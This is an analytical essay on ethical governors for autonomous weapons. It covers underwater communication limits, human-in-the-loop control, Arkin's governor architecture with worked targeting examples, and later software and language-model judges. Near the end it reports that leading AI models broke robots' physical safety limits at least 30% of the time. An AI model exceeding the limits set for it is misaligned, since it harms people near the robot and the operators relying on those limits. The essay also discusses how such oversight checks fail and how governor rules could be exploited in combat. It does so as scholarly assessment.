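# Ethical governors for autonomous weapons: when a robot needs an embedded ethical advisor and when a human operator suffices

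## Who decides to fire: degrees of human control and the question of a governor

An ethical governor is software that sits between a weapon's decision system and its trigger. It checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the force's orders, and blocks any that would violate them. The best-known version comes from a 2009 book by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A governor fits most naturally in an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. But many armed drones still have a human operator, and it isn't obvious what a governor would add when a person already makes the decision.

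Sean Welsh, a software engineer writing a doctorate on robot ethics, applied that question to armed underwater vehicles in *Lethal Autonomy in Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2015). He argued that a vehicle with no cable to its mother ship would need something like Arkin's governor if a navy tasked it with selecting and engaging targets. He thought the small boats and aircraft that a submarine's crew might launch and pilot themselves would not need one, though a navy might install one anyway to advise the operators and take over if the link failed.

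Welsh argues for the first part at some length but defends the second in a single clause, on the grounds that no governor is required because humans would be piloting. This assumes that a human pilot supplies whatever the governor would have supplied, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that is true.

### What a link can carry under water

A crew in Nevada can fly an aircraft over Afghanistan by satellite with live video, but nobody can control a submerged vehicle this way because salt water absorbs radio waves. Only the lowest frequencies get through, and they carry very little data. Welsh gives rates of a few hundred bits per second at very low frequency (VLF) and a few bits per minute at extremely low frequency (ELF).

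The sources support those figures. Gast (2019) gives about 200 bits per second as typical for VLF and attributes the limit to the antenna. Any practical VLF antenna is tiny compared with the wavelength, so it has to be extremely efficient to radiate enough power, and that efficiency reduces its bandwidth. For ELF, Lincoln Laboratory describes an early test in which the submarine USS Tinosa, under way in the North Atlantic, received a twenty-character message at 0.03 bits per second, or just under two bits a minute. Even at 200 bits per second, one uncompressed colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, about 390,000 bits, would take more than half an hour to send.

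A submerged submarine also cannot reply to messages at these frequencies, because transmitting takes an antenna far too large for it to carry, as SlashGear's *How Do Submarines Communicate Underwater?* explains. This matters more to Welsh's argument than the slow rate does, because a commander could fit an order to fire into a few bits but could not see what the weapon was about to hit.

Sound and light are the alternatives to radio, and both have improved. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean*, a 2024 survey, treats sound as the only wireless option under water beyond about 100 metres. Another paper, *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* (2025), gives rough maximum figures for each kind of link:

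| Link | Data rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Optical-fibre cable | 10 terabits per second | 10,000 m |
| Sound | 10 kilobits per second | 1,000 m |
| Light | 100 megabits per second | 100 m |
| Radio (higher frequencies) | 10 megabits per second | 1 m |

Other estimates differ, mostly because links carry data more slowly over longer distances and light travels farther in clear water than in murky water. Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, put the range of acoustic links at up to 20 kilometres and that of optical links at often no more than a few metres. *End-to-End Optical Propagation Modeling for Water-to-Air Channels* (2026) gives light a range of a few tens of metres in clear water. Sound travels through water at only about 1,500 metres per second, so over 20 kilometres a picture would reach the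 operator 13 seconds late, and the reply would take another 13 seconds.

The most striking recent advance is *E2E-WAVE* (Anjum, Jiang and Pompili, 2026), which sent 128-by-128-pixel video at 16 frames per second through an acoustic channel of about 2,300 bits per second. The software replaces each small patch of the picture with the nearest of 1,024 stock patterns and transmits a waveform for that pattern. The waveforms are trained so that similar-looking patterns have similar signals. When noise corrupts a signal, the receiver therefore tends to pick a similar-looking patch, and the frame remains usable. The tests replayed recordings of real underwater channels off Norway and in Brest harbour, and the system has not yet been tried with modems at sea.

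This trade-off is good for watching a reef or a pipeline but worrying for deciding whether to sink a ship, because the errors are plausible by design. The operator could see bare hull where there is a marking and would have no reason to suspect an error.

Welsh was a little too strict in writing that remote operation stops at the length of a cable. The University of Washington's SPURV, a research vehicle that grew out of US Navy funding in the 1950s, already took its steering commands by sound, according to Furgolle's *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (2026). In *Wireless teleoperation of HSURF artificial fish in complex paths* (2024), a person with a joystick steers a robot fish around a pool by acoustic modem, at one command every 1.6 seconds. Furgolle writes that vehicles no longer need a cable to send video from significant depth, though the same study calls broadband or long-range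 links unrealistic with current technology. A vehicle can also put up a mast or release a buoy and use ordinary radio, but these workarounds suit small vehicles badly, and anything on the surface is easier to find.

Today, the vehicle's own processors classify a target by sonar and send only the result, as a short text message over an acoustic link. Welsh did not consider that an untethered vehicle could therefore request a human's permission to fire, and receive an answer, without sending a picture.

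On 15 December 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that an underwater drone had struck a Russian submarine in port at Novorossiysk. If the claim is true, it was the first successful attack of its kind on a vessel, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine Claims World's First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025). Russia denied any damage. It is unclear whether a person or the drone itself was steering at the end. Naval News' *Ukraine strikes Russian submarine with 'Sub Sea Baby' drone* says the drone probably followed waypoints and then guided itself, but the SBU also seems to have had access to a harbour camera, which someone may have used to guide the drone live. A later SBU statement, *New details of unique special operation*, describes how the service first destroyed a patrol aircraft that could have spotted the drone, but does not explain how the drone was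 guided.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human control over weapons is usually described in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until the human approves, on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself but the human can stop it, and out of the loop if the human can do neither. (Welsh calls this last case "off the loop.") In a talk at the United Nations, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that these terms apply to a particular task, so a machine may steer by itself while a person picks the targets (CNAS 2015). It added that the terms apply regardless of how sophisticated the machine is, so even a very simple weapon can leave the human out of the loop.

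A remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator is the standard example of a weapon with a human in the loop, because the crew watches the video and decides each shot. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can work with a human on the loop. In automatic mode it detects and fires without waiting for approval, because a sailor would be too slow, but the crew can shut it off. The Israeli Harpy is the usual example of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop. Once launched, it searches for enemy radar transmitters and attacks the ones it finds. Eurasia Review's *Lethal Autonomous Systems And The Future Of Warfare* lists both the Phalanx and the Harpy among weapons that already have some autonomy.

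These labels describe a situation rather than a property of the weapon, and the situation can change in the middle of a mission. The Mk 48, the US Navy's heavyweight torpedo, trails a thin wire back to the submarine. NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships and weapons, says the wire carries updates on the target's movements to the torpedo and sends the torpedo's data back to the crew. The crew can correct the torpedo's course while the wire holds, but if it breaks, human supervision ends within a second or so. The torpedo then switches to fully autonomous homing, according to Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025).

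The crew has normally chosen a particular ship before the wire breaks, so losing the wire takes away their chance to change their minds but leaves the original choice in place. There is more cause for concern if the torpedo misses. The Royal Australian Navy, which also uses the Mk 48, says the torpedo runs programmed search, acquisition and attack procedures and can attack again several times. On the second pass, it may be looking for a target with nobody watching, and the crew's choice of the first ship does not protect another ship that has moved into the area.

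Jeffrey Caton, writing for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, concludes that doctrine should treat autonomy as a function that varies, not a fixed property of a system. Autonomy can also vary between the parts of one weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility, and cite a Samsung sentry gun that picks out targets by itself but leaves the trigger to a person.

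The loop terms also don't indicate how well a human judges before approving. Suppose an underwater vehicle sends the words "frigate, four kilometres" and an officer replies "fire". The officer is in the loop but has judged only the machine's label. Firlej and Taeihagh quote the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which made much the same point that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. If that is right, having a human in the loop isn't enough to show that a governor would be redundant.

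### The rules a governor would apply

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how force may be used in armed conflict. A few of their rules are central to this debate.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. At sea this means telling a patrol boat from a prawn trawler, which Welsh considers far easier than telling insurgents from civilians in a counter-insurgency on land. In Waziristan, shepherds and Taliban fighters might both have beards, wear robes and carry AK-47s, so only long observation of their behaviour can distinguish them. There are also fewer objects to tell apart at sea, with about 100,000 merchant ships and a few thousand warships, compared with countless houses, cars and schools on land. Some civilian objects, such as hospital ships, have special protection and carry markings to show it.

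Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. Sinking a small patrol boat moored against a crowded ferry would almost certainly violate this rule. Sinking a missile cruiser in the same berth is harder to judge, and the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

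Attackers must also take precautions, which means doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing a time and method that spare civilians, and calling the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. In one of Arkin's test cases, the drone holds its fire until a tank has moved away from civilian objects. A crew that sees a ferry crossing its torpedo's path has the same duty, but can act on it only while the guidance wire is intact.

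A person who is hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, is no longer a lawful target. This includes sailors in the water after their ship has sunk and a crew that surrenders after a first torpedo misses. The second case is a problem for torpedoes that turn round and attack again after a miss.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. A navy might forbid its submarines to fire on any vessel outside a declared zone, even a warship they could legally sink. Some of these rules are classified, so outsiders cannot always tell what a governor would have to enforce.

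### Deciding, advising and vetoing

People use "ethical governor" for software that does quite different jobs. Suppose a ship has what may be a red cross on its hull.

In an autonomous weapon, the targeting software proposes to attack the ship and the governor permits or blocks the attack. No human sees the proposal, so the two programs together decide whether to fire, and nobody can catch the mistake if the governor wrongly permits the attack.

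An ethical advisor might display a warning that a target may be a hospital ship. The operator can then look again, wait, or fire anyway. The advisor's errors do harm only if the operator believes a mistaken warning or was relying on a warning that never appeared.

An embedded veto can stop a weapon from launching after the operator has pressed the button. It can prevent an attack but never start one, so its characteristic error is to block a lawful attack, possibly while the enemy is shooting back. Some systems may also give the operator an override, an action that reverses the software's decision. If the override takes only a second button press, the veto amounts to strong advice.

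Under Welsh's third suggestion, a governor advises operators and takes over when the link fails, so it changes from advisor to decider just when no one can correct it. The two roles need different settings. An advisor can flag every third ship as doubtful because an operator can dismiss the warning. A decider with the same setting would block many lawful attacks, while a looser setting would let more unlawful ones through.

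A governor also cannot replace the operator of a remotely piloted weapon by itself, because it only blocks attacks. If the weapon loses its operator and nothing on board is proposing attacks, it will not fire. To keep fighting, it also needs targeting software, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

### Five answers

Welsh's question has drawn five main answers, some of them compatible. Arkin and others defend a governor for weapons that act alone, where no human can judge the attack as it happens. A rival view is that human judgement is enough, whether a person exercises it during the attack or writes it into the weapon's orders before launch. A third keeps the human in charge but adds an advisor that warns of possible breaches. A fourth would give the weapon a narrow power to refuse a human's order, such as one to strike a marked hospital. The last is that nobody should rely on governors,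 because the software cannot do what its defenders expect or because it would make dangerous weapons easier to accept.

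## The case for a governor in weapons that act alone

Ronald Arkin predicts that wars will continue and that armies will end up sending autonomous robots to fight in them. He hopes that nobody will ever need such robots. But if they are coming, he argues, engineers should try to make them obey the laws of war, and he thinks they might eventually do so better than soldiers do. The governor came out of a three-year project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that the US Army Research Office funded. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the goal as an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot may do.

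### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. The most persuasive is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching person is armed may die waiting to find out, but if a robot waits too long, the army loses a machine.

Engineers can also build a robot without fear or anger, which Arkin blames for much criminal behaviour in war. A robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this helped lead the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and could combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working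 alongside soldiers could also report any crimes it observed, and its presence might discourage soldiers from committing them.

The first reason is a good argument for taking people out of the vehicle, but not yet for taking them out of the decision, because the operator of a remotely piloted drone is also in no danger and can wait. To justify removing people from the decision, Arkin needs the claims about emotion and information, which are harder to establish.

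Arkin doesn't think distance from the battlefield stops people from acting unethically. He describes drone crews in Nevada as an example of "numbed killing", in which technology hides from people that they are killing. He also cites abuses of the Predator and Reaper while a human operator was directly in charge. If he is right, his case also counts against Sean Welsh's view that a piloted weapon needs no governor.

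Arkin asks only that a robot behave better than human soldiers in comparable circumstances, because even an imperfect robot would then save civilian lives. Many respondents to the project's opinion survey wanted more than that. Arkin reports that 66% favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and more than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the general public may well be warier.

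### The evidence about soldiers

Arkin's main evidence that soldiers' ethical conduct could improve is a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office. In late summer 2006, the office surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq. Some of the answers he reproduces are below.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
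| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the job done.

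An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and credited leadership and training. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people or property, which was reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

Still, the survey is weaker support for a governor than Arkin suggests. A governor blocks unlawful attacks, so it would not have prevented a kick or a smashed door. The survey also questioned troops fighting insurgents among civilians, a kind of war for which Arkin himself doesn't recommend autonomous weapons. In Robohub's 2017 interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he said these weapons should be kept for high-intensity combat between states.

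The finding that most helps Arkin's case is that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. This is only a correlation, but it is the one his argument predicts. He also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans that concerns killing more directly. All the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had witnessed atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures count witnesses together with killers. None of these numbers can be compared with the record of an autonomous weapon, because nobody has measured how often one with a governor would attack the wrong people.

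### How the governor decides

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, traces the governor's name to the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. The ethical governor must keep the robot from carrying out any unethical lethal action. If the robot proposes one, the governor either blocks it or replaces it with an acceptable alternative.

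The prototype first generates evidence from the proposed action, the robot's sensor output and facts about the mission, such as the boundaries of the kill zone, where the robot may fire. The evidence consists of simple statements, for example that the target is inside the kill zone or close to a medical facility. The prototype posts these statements on a shared list called the blackboard, which it rebuilds each time the robot proposes an action.

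The sensors are supposed to classify each target, for example as combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. Commanders set a minimum certainty before the mission, and a target identified with less certainty than that is not eligible for attack. The robot can then move to get a better look.

The governor compares the evidence with its constraints. Each constraint is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), its legal or military origin, a description in English, an on/off switch, and a logical formula. The formula for protecting cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both parts are true, the prohibition applies.

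The design keeps constraints in two stores. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and two people must authorise any alteration. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. A component called the constraint marshaller fetches all active constraints from both stores and passes them to the constraint interpreter, which tests them against the blackboard.

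The robot can fire only if the attack breaches no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The second condition is needed because the laws of war forbid many attacks but don't order anyone to attack. An enemy truck alone in a desert may be a lawful target, but the commander may have good reasons not to attack it. The obligations supply the order, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". One obligation is enough because each is a separate reason to fire, whereas breaching any prohibition makes the attack wrong.

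In plain terms, the algorithm is:

```
While a commander has authorised lethal force,
military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility:

    If certainty about the target is below the threshold:
        hold fire

    Else if any active prohibition applies:
        hold fire
        If the target has surrendered or is out of action through wounds:
            tell friendly forces to take a prisoner
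        Else:
            report, replan and continue the mission

    Else if no active obligation applies:
        hold fire and continue the mission

    Else:
        search for an acceptable weapon and release position
        If the search succeeds:
            fire
        Else:
            hold fire and continue the mission
```

As a result, the weapon does not fire if an officer forgets to enter an obligation, but nothing in the governor's logic stops an attack if a programmer forgets to enter the prohibition against it. Missing prohibitions matter because Arkin never tried to encode all the laws of war. He told Robohub that doing so was impossible for now, and that the programmers should pick out the rules relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building.

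The last component is the lethality permitter, which controls access to the weapons. When the interpreter finds a breach, it sends the permitter a message to suppress the attack. It also reports the violated constraint to the planning software, so that the robot or its commander can change the plan. This is an advantage of using explicit logic. A neural network might judge some cases better, but, as Arkin points out, it can't explain its decision this way.

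The governor is one part of the design. Another builds ethical limits into each of the robot's behaviours, so fewer bad proposals reach the governor. A responsibility advisor deals with the human operator, and an "ethical adaptor" reacts after something has gone wrong.

### Weighing collateral damage

If an attack passes the interpreter, the collateral damage estimator searches for a proportionate way to carry it out. It starts with the most effective weapon for the target, finds every position from which that weapon could be released and still destroy the target, and rejects any that breach a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, combatants and friendly troops, and it selects the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high, it repeats the process with a less effective weapon. If no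 weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

The prototype used made-up figures for each weapon. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
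| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

To decide how much carnage is too much, the estimator looks up the target's military necessity, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
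| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

These values are also hypothetical, and it would be unfair to treat them as Arkin's view of how many civilians a target is worth. But the form of the table is part of the design, and it leaves the hard judgements to people. A person assigns the necessity score, and someone also has to decide how many deaths count as "low" and fill in the cells. The software then applies those decisions very consistently. As the table stands, no level of collateral damage would block an attack at necessity 5, though the law requires proportionality for every target, however important.

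### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone flying a hunter-killer mission over two kill zones. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its control system tried to attack every enemy it identified. This would be a terrible policy in a real weapon, but it gave the governor attacks to stop. The targets had a military necessity value of 2.

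In one case, which the team modelled loosely on a real event, the drone finds a muster of enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The control system proposes to attack. The evidence generator posts that the target is a muster, has been identified, is inside the kill zone and is close to a cultural landmark, the cemetery. The last fact triggers the prohibition on attacks near cultural property. The governor suppresses the attack without considering obligations or weapons, and tells the commander why.

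This is the right answer for a funeral, but the rule is blunt. Its formula forbids attacks on anything near cultural property, although its full description forbids only attacks on the property itself. The formula also has no exception for soldiers who use the cemetery as a firing position, so the governor would spare them too, and an enemy who worked this out could exploit it.

In the other, harder case, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The obligation to engage enemy convoys applies and no prohibition covers the convoy itself, so the governor moves on to the search, starting with the GBU-12.

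The estimator rejects release positions where the blast would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that. It also rejects those where the blast would damage the apartment building, because that would be too much harm for a target of this importance. It eventually finds a position that spares both buildings but not the taxi, whose occupants may die. The table allows low collateral damage for a necessity of 2, so the governor permits the attack. If a commander had scored the convoy at 1, the governor would have forbidden the same bomb from the same position.

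The drone's search covers weapons, targeting patterns and release positions but not time, so the drone can fire once it finds an acceptable attack, without waiting for the convoy to drive clear. A human crew might have asked whether the convoy would be somewhere emptier in ten minutes.

The way the search chooses a weapon is also a problem. Arkin and colleagues want the governor to follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which says that attackers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely tolerate them as a side effect. The search does this when it compares release positions. But it begins with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as one passes, so in the convoy case it never tries the Hellfire. With a radius of 20 feet instead of 2,000, a missile would probably have spared the taxi. The prototype gives one Hellfire only a 20% chance of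 success, but the drone had four, and if the shots were independent, their combined chance would be about 59%. Perhaps that isn't high enough to justify giving up a 90% chance, but a lawful attacker should at least consider it, and a programmer could easily change the search to include this option.

### What the demonstration took for granted

Arkin's team openly makes one assumption that matters more than the rest, which is that the governor will have accurate identification of targets and a reliable measure of how uncertain each identification is. They concede that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" when they wrote, though they expected machines to eventually do it better than people. In both cases, the simulator provided the facts, so the drone never had to work out from a grainy picture that the men were soldiers or that the field was a cemetery.

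In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics. They found the same shortcut in the case studies, which either used very simple methods to interpret the world or had the relevant facts supplied from outside. They thought the difficult step from sensor data to a statement like "the target has surrendered" was particularly neglected.

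Whether software can now make that step is a separate question. The demonstration shows that a fairly simple program can apply rules in the right order and give its reasons, provided the facts are right and someone has encoded the right rules. That is useful because many unlawful attacks involve people who knew the rule and the facts and fired anyway, and the governor would stop those attacks. The demonstration doesn't test Arkin's larger claim that robots could outperform soldiers, because it involved no soldiers and no real battlefield.

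Arkin told Robohub that the prototype "was not intended to be fielded" and that it was one way to build such a system, not necessarily the best. The work ended around 2010. He wanted any eventual use to be narrow and predictable, and Welsh's underwater vehicle fits that description better than a robot patrolling a city does. A navy could plausibly write down most of the rules that matter for attacking warships in a declared zone.

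### A running total of guilt

Although Arkin counts the absence of emotion as an advantage, he makes an exception for guilt. The ethical adaptor gives the robot a number representing guilt, which rises when an attack does more harm than predicted or when a human criticises the robot's conduct. Arkin and colleagues are clear that the robot doesn't feel anything. The number can only rise during a mission, unless an operator steps in. Each time the number passes a threshold, the adaptor disables more of the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once it reaches the maximum, the robot is limited to tasks like reconnaissance until humans have reviewed what happened.

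In simplified form, the guilt from one attack is a scaling factor multiplied by a weighted sum of harms. The weights in the demonstration were arbitrary: 1 for each civilian killed or wounded, 50 for each step by which civilian casualties exceed what the target's importance allows, and 25 for each such step in damage to civilian buildings. Any friendly casualty sets guilt to the maximum. The scaling factor falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important.

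In the worked example, a robot helicopter drops a bomb after predicting no civilian harm. The blast kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor computes:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum is 100, and 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter continues with Hellfire missiles and causes more unexpected casualties at its next target. It then reaches the maximum and loses the use of all its weapons.

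Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points come from the two deaths themselves. The rest come from the harm having exceeded the permitted limit. An attack that killed twenty civilians within that limit would add just 15 points on the same mission. "Guilt" is therefore a misleading name for the number, which mostly measures how badly the robot's predictions are failing. It is still worth monitoring, since a robot that keeps underestimating the harm it does should stop firing.

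The adaptor also depends on information about what happened. In the example, nearby ground forces discover the two bodies. A weapon that has lost contact with everyone would have to rely on its own sensors, and a torpedo that explodes on impact can't inspect anything afterward. The adaptor would therefore work worst in the isolated weapons for which the governor seems most necessary.

### Later governors

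The idea has had most of its success outside weapons. Arkin's own laboratory adapted the governor to help people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose control of their facial muscles. Carers may then misread a blank face as indifference, and the relationship suffers. The new governor monitors the two people instead of a robot's targeting system. If one of them starts shouting or walks out of the room, it has the robot speak or gesture to calm things down. Robohub reports that its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the Geneva Conventions. The new governor can also initiate actions, while the original could only block what another program proposed.

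Other researchers replaced the fixed list of forbidden actions with prediction. In the "consequence engines" that Alan Winfield and colleagues built in Bristol, a robot simulates the results of each available action, including how nearby people and robots will move. It can then step in the way of someone about to walk into danger. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that ranks plans by the principles they violate. Its developers used model checking, which searches all the states a program can reach, to verify that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only when every other plan is worse. Dennis and Fisher say the field generally credits Arkin's team with building the first ethical reasoner, but that prototype had no comparable proof of how it would behave, and a weapon would need such a proof more than most machines do.

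Some newer work allows for exceptions, which the cemetery rule lacked. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules with "hedge clauses", which replace the normal response with another under certain conditions. If several clauses apply, the last one takes priority. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes a cumulative score, called mechanical guilt, for how far a machine strays from acceptable behaviour over time. The paper presents this as an advance on governors that assess one action at a time, though Arkin's adaptor already kept a running total in 2009.

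The governor that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, designed for robot arms shows what happens when a trained model takes over the judging. It uses DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The model reads a description of the arm's next task and gives a probability that it is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score:

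risk = 0.6 × probability of unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the probability of the more likely answer, and variance is the spread between the two probabilities. If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The formula is a little odd because, with only two possible answers, the spread is largest when the model is most confident, so the third term partly cancels the second.

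More seriously, the model isn't very accurate. On the test descriptions, it recognised 866 unsafe cases, missed 419 (about a third) and raised 324 false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 73%. During training, its error on new examples rose while its error on the training examples fell almost to zero, a sign that it was memorising them. The experiments were simulations, and the model was given only text, not camera images. Missing a third of the dangerous tasks is bad enough in a robot arm and would be worse in a weapon. Arkin's logic would avoid this sort of mistake only because it starts from facts that somebody else has already established.

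Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) describe a military version of the same shift in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*. They simulated drones and ground robots guarding a checkpoint. One language model turns an operator's command into a plan, and a "judge" model checks the plan against operational rules before anything moves. The best of the four models they tried, Gemma-2B, succeeded in every test with a delay of about four seconds. The tests involved tasks such as watching a gate or replacing a drone with a low battery, which are very different from deciding whether to kill someone.

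Two design choices make it a weaker check than Arkin's interpreter. The judge is the same model as the planner with different instructions, so both may make the same mistake. The system also retrieves only the three rules whose wording best matches the command. If a command to strike a vehicle didn't resemble the rule about hospitals, the system might not give the judge that rule. Arkin's interpreter tests every active constraint every time, which is safer for a list of prohibitions.

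Another recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would bind a weapon more tightly to human orders. It would turn rules of engagement and the commander's intent into clauses that a machine enforces, much like Arkin's short-term memory. For some classes of attack, it would also require an "allow" from separate systems belonging to several designated officers, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. It leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses governors as a way to reassure rivals. A state might convince them that it can't strike first if its weapons could fire only in response to aggression. The software would then have to withstand deception by its own operators as well as by the enemy, which is much more than Arkin required.

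### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The largest recent effort in this area is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would behave in it. The programme isn't building a governor, and DARPA says on its *ASIMOV* page that it is developing neither autonomous systems nor algorithms for them.

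Arkin's comparison with soldiers has always lacked a measurement of this kind. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with recipients including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. One of them, to CoVar, is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

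One published result is a benchmark, *REBAR*, from Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026). They say DARPA funded the work without naming the programme, but several of them work at Kitware, which has a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract. Others work at the simulation company Duality AI (2025), which announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV.

REBAR breaks broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that can be observed in a simulator. One example is whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half the frames in which the vehicle is visible. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100 that depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the difficulty, so a drone gets no credit for coping with thick fog if it was flying very low at the time. REBAR reports the share of tests a drone passed and the difficulty of those it passed.

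The score and the pass rate need to be read together. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes two tests with difficulties of 30 and 80, and scores 30. On the next run it fails the easier test, and its score rises to 80 while its pass rate falls to half. An official who read only the score would prefer the second run.

Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that searches for targets, such as a mobile radar, and marks them. They varied the drone's direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians across 215 set-ups. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions, and the researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

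The failure isn't very surprising, because none of the drone's conditions for acting on a target concerned bystanders. It required a confident detection, views from several angles and consistent labels from frame to frame. The software could recognise civilians, but apparently nothing made it hold back because of them. This is some of the better evidence for Arkin's basic idea, because it shows that accurate perception doesn't produce restraint by itself. A governor with a single prohibition on marking targets near civilians could have used information the drone already had. Diller and colleagues didn't test one, so how much it would have helped is unknown.

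DARPA's programme shares its name with Google DeepMind's unrelated set of safety tests for robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes an early version of the tests, along with written "constitutions" that a language model amends by imagining situations in which their rules would go wrong. A later version tests whether models stay within the physical limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the limits at least 30% of the time. Those models date from 2025 and their successors are considerably stronger, but a developer who wanted to replace Arkin's explicit rules with a language model would still need to show a far lower rate before connecting it to a weapon.

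## The case that human judgement is enough, live or written into orders

Sean Welsh claims briefly that a piloted weapon needs no governor, and there is a good argument for this. If a competent person already checks every attack against the rules, a governor will nearly always reach the same result. When the results differ, the software will often have misread the scene. The governor would then mostly add mistakes, such as blocking a lawful shot while the enemy is firing at the troops below.

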